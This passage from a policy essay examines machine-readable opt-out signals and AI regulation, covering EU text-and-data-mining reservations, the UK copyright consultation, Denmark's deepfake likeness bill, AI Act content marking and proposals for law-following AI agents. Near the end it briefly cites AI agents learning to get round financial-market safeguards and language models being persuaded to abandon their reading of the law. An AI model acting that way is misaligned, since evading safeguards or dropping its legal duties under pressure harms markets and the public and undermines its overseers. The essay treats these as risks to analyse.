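Training comes closest to having all five parts. Live answers lack a shared opt-out format and a clear duty to check for opt-outs, but a legislator could add both without inventing a new right. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that its proposed opt-out exception would also have covered live retrieval, as far as this involves copying and analysing works. A rule in robots.txt would have been a valid opt-out. Current UK law is stricter on paper, because a company that copies protected pages in the UK to answer questions needs a licence unless an existing exception applies. Publishers there therefore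 have a claim even if they haven't opted out.

Courts could also widen the EU rule. *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* (Gauci, 2025) reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has already treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. It says that if the Court of Justice agreed, Article 4 would govern almost all automated reading of the open web. A reservation would then matter for many more uses.

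A site that wants to stop an AI agent from placing orders has to rely mainly on contract or computer access law, and Amazon has so far failed with computer access law. A legislature could create a new right for website operators to refuse automated purchases and posts. This would be easier to justify than a right to refuse automated reading, because an order or a comment changes something on the operator's own service. But some customers use an agent because they cannot see the page or operate a mouse, and the law would have to protect them from a blanket refusal.

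### A person's face and voice

Denmark's government wants to give everyone a right against realistic imitations of their appearance and voice. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. The bill would ban sharing such imitations without consent, and one of its main aims is to make platforms remove them quickly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that an earlier draft extended the protection to 50 years after death and relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content, for enforcement.

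The Danish bill's start date has slipped more than once. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* gave it as 31 March 2026, IP Helpdesk (2026) gave it as 1 July, and Stampe now hopes for the turn of the year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted in October that parliament still had to approve the bill. Parliament does not appear to have done so by early December.

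The bill would create a right that a signal could invoke, but it makes a signal unnecessary because it protects people who have not opted out. An opt-out would work badly here because a video generator could look up a refusal only if it could match a face to a name. People who wanted to be left alone would have to put their faces in a register that AI companies could search. A consent signal would be less intrusive. An actor who sells the use of their voice could publish a signed licence for companies to check, and nobody else would have to register anything.

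The ban also applies only once a fake video is shared. The developer of the model that made the video does not obviously breach the ban, and the victim may learn of the video only after thousands of people have watched it. A duty on the model to refuse would apply earlier, when the user requests the video, but the model would have to infer from a short prompt whether the person depicted had consented and whether the user intended satire.

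Some critics think copyright law is the wrong place for the rule. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) records an October 2025 question in the Danish parliament that cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz's description of the Danish and Dutch bills as the "Right idea, wrong legal framework". The question contrasted copyright's traditional role of encouraging sharing through licences and payment with the Danish bill's aim of preventing sharing. This criticism of the framework is fair, but it would not weaken the right itself, which could stand equally well in a separate statute.

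Other governments have made less progress. The European Commission has promised Parliament that it will examine the issue under copyright, personality rights or AI policy. The UK government is exploring a new personality right, and Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) reports that the government planned a consultation on digital replicas.

### Harm that no individual can refuse

A general prohibition, rather than individual opt-outs, should cover requests such as a user asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The possible victims do not know about the request, and they deserve protection whether or not they have published an objection. Their objections would add nothing to a ban, and no single person's consent should lift it.

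Copyright addresses the problem only incidentally. A chemistry journal could reserve the rights in its papers and so keep a dangerous method out of some training data. But it would be using a right it holds as a publisher, and it could sell a training licence at any time. Other sites may also describe the same method in their own words, which the reservation does not cover.

The AI omnibus contains general prohibitions on two other kinds of harm. Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026) reports that in June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of recognisable people without their consent. Consent cannot make the abuse material lawful. Adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, but they do not have to object in advance to be protected.

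### Why the model is attractive where it fits

With a machine-readable signal, each website operator chooses its own limits and the law only has to give those choices effect. A regulator could not write separate rules for millions of websites. A poetry magazine can refuse training while a museum welcomes it, and neither has to negotiate with every AI company.

Simple signals are also easy to check, because software gets the same result every time it reads the same line in robots.txt. Lawmakers can use a format that already exists, as the EU did with robots.txt and California did with Global Privacy Control, so site operators don't have to build an entirely new system.

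In one respect, the opt-out model works better for limits on use than for training. OpenAI told the UK government that if rightholders could opt out at any time, each new training run would need a legal review, which would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". An agent, by contrast, can read a site's rules when it arrives, so a new rule takes effect on the next visit and nobody has to remove anything from an AI model.

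### Concepts that software cannot settle

People have tried to turn law into code for decades. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London wrote much of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. The program could work out how the Act's conditions depended on one another, but a person still had to specify whether an applicant was of good character. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier illustrated the underlying difficulty using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates.

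The Danish bill depends on several terms of this kind. In the draft that IP Helpdesk describes, the right does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same limit in the bill introduced in October. The Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. Stampe concedes that the line around satire will be difficult to draw and leaves it to the courts, but a filter inside an image generator would have to decide whether an image is satire in a fraction of a second.

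Defenders of signals can reply that a signal doesn't have to contain the whole law. A copyright reservation records only the rightholder's refusal. Courts still decide whether the copying was for scientific research or whether another exception applies, and nobody has tried to put those questions into robots.txt. This reply works when the refusal covers a definite act, such as using a page for training or pressing a particular button, but not for a rule such as "no misleading imitations", because applying that rule requires the difficult judgement of whether an imitation is misleading.

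Gauci raises a different concern, about who can understand a rule once it is in code. On Gauci's reading, the first Hamburg judgment treated a reservation as a declaration that one person makes to others, while the Amsterdam court treated it as a technical protocol. Gauci argues that recognising only the protocol would make the law "executable by machines yet opaque to citizens" and shift power to the large publishers and platforms that can write the code, but that always accepting ordinary language would place an unworkable burden on developers. Gauci would require machine-readable reservations on the open web and accept plain-language statements for material behind a login or paywall.

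That compromise fits the wording of Article 4 well, but it does little for a photographer who publishes on an open site run by someone else. Rules about agents also need to protect the agents' users. A customer whose agent refuses to finish a task should be able to find out which rule stopped it. A law could therefore require a plain explanation beside each coded rule, but it would then have to specify which prevails if the two differ.

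### Breaches that leave no trace

Nobody outside a company can see whether its model used an opted-out article to write an answer. If the company also keeps its crawling and retrieval records secret, a right to opt out may be impossible to enforce.

In its March 2026 resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament asked for crawlers to identify themselves to site operators and for AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. Under its proposal, if a provider failed to meet its transparency duties in full, the law would presume that it had used protected works for training, live retrieval or other processing by a model, unless the provider produced evidence to rebut this. If the rightholder won in court, the provider would also have to pay reasonable legal costs.

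A presumption would help a newspaper that has a log of suspicious visits but cannot see what happened next. It would also give companies a reason to keep good records, which would be their defence. But a small developer with poor records could lose a case about works it never used. Parliament limits this risk by applying the presumption only when a provider has not been transparent, but the scheme would be fair only if small companies could realistically meet the transparency duties.

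Lawmakers can also choose rules whose breach is visible. If an agent breaks a ban on posting, the post itself is evidence, and a rule that a person must confirm a purchase can require the agent's software to record the confirmation. Breaking a rule such as "Do not let my article influence your reasoning" leaves nothing comparable to inspect. Conversations in which a system gives dangerous technical help are private, but regulators and researchers can ask the same questions themselves and show that the system answers them, without proving that any particular person received the answer.

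### Refusals by people with no right to refuse

Software usually cannot tell whether the person behind a signal had the right to refuse, as with the refusals that Shoptet writes for its shops. Respondents to the UK consultation also raised the case of a joint author who opts out when the others do not.

The experiments with filtered data suggest that developers lose very little in training by obeying a refusal that the site operator had no right to make. Obeying one does more harm when the signal controls an agent, for example when a site forbids agents to press "Cancel". A law could let the user override the site in listed cases and penalise operators that knowingly publish such refusals. Software could recognise listed cases more easily than it could apply a general standard of fairness.

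Large platforms could create the "accidental monopolies" that Hinfey warns of. The UK government notes that Reddit already has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. A shop with a large share of online sales could similarly admit only its own agents, using a protection meant for websites to block its competitors.

Competition law covers part of this. The European Commission reminded Parliament that the Digital Markets Act stops designated gatekeepers from favouring their own services in rankings. But a rule on rankings does not by itself oblige a shop to let another company's agent in. The EU's research exception, which no contract can override, is the better model. A law on agent signals could list some uses that no site may refuse, such as assistive technology or security testing, and let operators decide on the rest. That would limit site operators' veto while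 still letting small sites turn away other bots.

### Whether silence should mean permission

Copyright normally treats silence as refusal. Article 4 reverses this for mining, and much of the opposition to opt-outs is about that reversal more than any opt-out format. UK Music told the British government that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". The US Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI. According to Rendle and colleagues, the Office found an opt-out inconsistent with the principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent, and doubted how effective opt-outs would be. It accepted that Congress could consider an exception for training. Rendle told the panel that an opt-out is a kind of loss for both sides, because some developers don't want a duty to look for opt-outs and rightholders don't want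 the burden of refusing.

In December 2024 the British government proposed, as its preferred option, a data mining exception with a machine-readable opt-out, similar to the EU's. Only 3% of the 11,520 responses to its consultation supported that option, while 10% supported leaving the law as it was and 81% wanted licences to be compulsory in all cases. Very few wanted a broad exception without an opt-out. The figures do not measure public opinion, because most responses came from rightholders and the creative industries. Many also repeated template letters, and the government counted each response separately.

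Opponents disagreed about how many rightsholders would opt out. Several AI developers thought that easy opt-outs would be so popular that little useful material would remain under the exception. Creators thought that opting out would be so laborious that most works would stay available, and that small creators would be the least likely to do it. The measurements described earlier give both predictions some support, since few ordinary websites refuse training but most leading news publishers block AI crawlers. An opt-out therefore seems to take the most from those who never use it, even if many of them would object when asked.

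On 18 March 2026 the government announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government’s preferred way forward". Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that technology secretary Liz Kendall said the government no longer had any preferred option, and that sources close to her predecessor had played down the proposal as early as May 2025. The government has not permanently ruled out an opt-out, but it first wants more evidence, including on how copyright affects the use of autonomous agents.

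The European Parliament had taken a more definite position eight days earlier, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to its own summary. It called current opt-outs "often impractical". For training, it asked the Commission to assess a limited number of standard machine-readable formats, with the EU Intellectual Property Office managing the list of exclusions. Parliament said a new system should not cancel refusals that rightholders have already made. For live retrieval and other uses beyond training, it wanted companies to obtain express consent.

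The resolution is not law. In its reply, the Commission promised only to evaluate, as part of its review of the directive, whether existing legislation can limit the harm when AI answers replace journalism. But Parliament's distinction shows that the same file could work with either default. If a site states no preference in the IETF's draft vocabulary, a company could treat that as permission under an opt-out law, but under Parliament's proposal it would need a "y".

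Parliament argues that consent should be required because live answers compete with a publisher's own product every day. But a small site that would welcome the exposure would have to learn how to give consent, and most sites never change these settings. If silence meant refusal, chatbots might end up relying on the large publishers that have signed contracts with their developers. A collective licence, which Parliament also suggests, could cover small publishers without requiring each one to act.

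For AI behaviour more generally, silence can reasonably count as permission when refusing takes little effort and a mistake is easy to correct. An agent reading an ordinary shop page meets both conditions, since people visit websites without asking first. Posting in someone's name does not obviously meet them. Publishing a fake video of a person meets neither, because the victim would have to opt out in advance with companies they have never heard of, and nobody can withdraw the video from everyone who has seen it.

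### Marks on what AI systems produce

The AI Act already includes a duty to apply machine-readable marking when a system is in use. Under Article 50, providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty applies from 2 August 2026.

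As with Article 53, a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The final version, from 10 June 2026, acknowledges that no single marking technique can currently meet all the Act's requirements, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Signatories should use at least two layers where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark embedded in the image. They are also expected to offer tools that let users, journalists and authorities check for the marks. A separate part covers the visible labels that anyone who publishes a deepfake must add.

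Here the signal travels in the opposite direction, from the AI company to everyone else, so it doesn't depend on a photographer knowing how to edit a file or on proof that anyone holds a right. Detection is also easier, because a regulator can generate a picture and test it. The law also set the required result before the industry had agreed on a format, whereas the lack of an agreed format has weakened the legal effect of reservations.

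Marking is a much less ambitious limit, though, because it requires disclosure but restricts almost nothing the system can generate. Like a photographer's metadata, some marks may also disappear when someone edits or converts a file, which is one reason for using two layers. And a person who wants to deceive others can use a model that adds no marks.

The two approaches could still support each other in the likeness case. A platform could use a mark to identify a video as synthetic and a signed licence to confirm that the person shown has agreed. It would have grounds to look more closely at a marked video with no licence, but it could not conclude that the video was illegal, because satire needs no licence under the Danish bill.

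### Systems built to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal as one in which developers would build advanced agents to obey the law in general, and to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The argument starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent who breaks the law on an employer's instructions remains responsible for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit by passing harm on to others. Employers would escape that restraint if software took over the same work without a duty to obey the law.

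Designing agents to follow the law covers the cases for which signals are least suited. A law-following agent would apply a general ban on weapons assistance even if no one had opted out. It could also question a signal, for instance by considering whether consumer law allows a site to stop agents from cancelling a subscription.

Existing law is hard to extend to AI systems because it assumes that humans are the ones acting. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions which are harmless when people take them may do damage at an AI system's speed or scale. Its example is many sophisticated agents learning to get round safeguards against financial market manipulation. Many offences also require intent or another guilty state of mind (mens rea), and these concepts do not apply straightforwardly to an AI system. Helping a stranger to build a weapon may be a crime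 only if the helper knows what the help is for. A chatbot could therefore give dangerous advice without clearly breaking a law, unless lawmakers wrote the prohibition with AI systems in mind.

An agent would also have to act while the law was unsettled. The two US courts that considered Perplexity's shopping agent reached opposite conclusions within five months, although Amazon's refusal had not changed. If an agent treats every doubtful act as illegal, companies can control it with weak legal threats, but the duty restrains it very little if it assumes such acts are legal. The law does not yet specify how cautious an agent should be, so the developer has to decide.

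*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging field of research that must answer whether and why AI agents should obey the law, and considers it reckless to wait for a solution. It also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines which operate properly are "embodiments of law". That is a good description of a crawler that matches addresses against robots.txt, because the program can only apply the rule. A language model reading a statute is more like a person, since it can misunderstand the text or be persuaded to abandon its interpretation.

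The two designs can therefore be combined, with fixed software enforcing a site's specific refusals and the model applying broader prohibitions and exceptions. A signal would also let a law-following agent read whether a site objects instead of inferring it from the site's terms. But the agent's duties would still come from the law, so it would have no legal reason to obey a permissions file that no law or contract makes binding.
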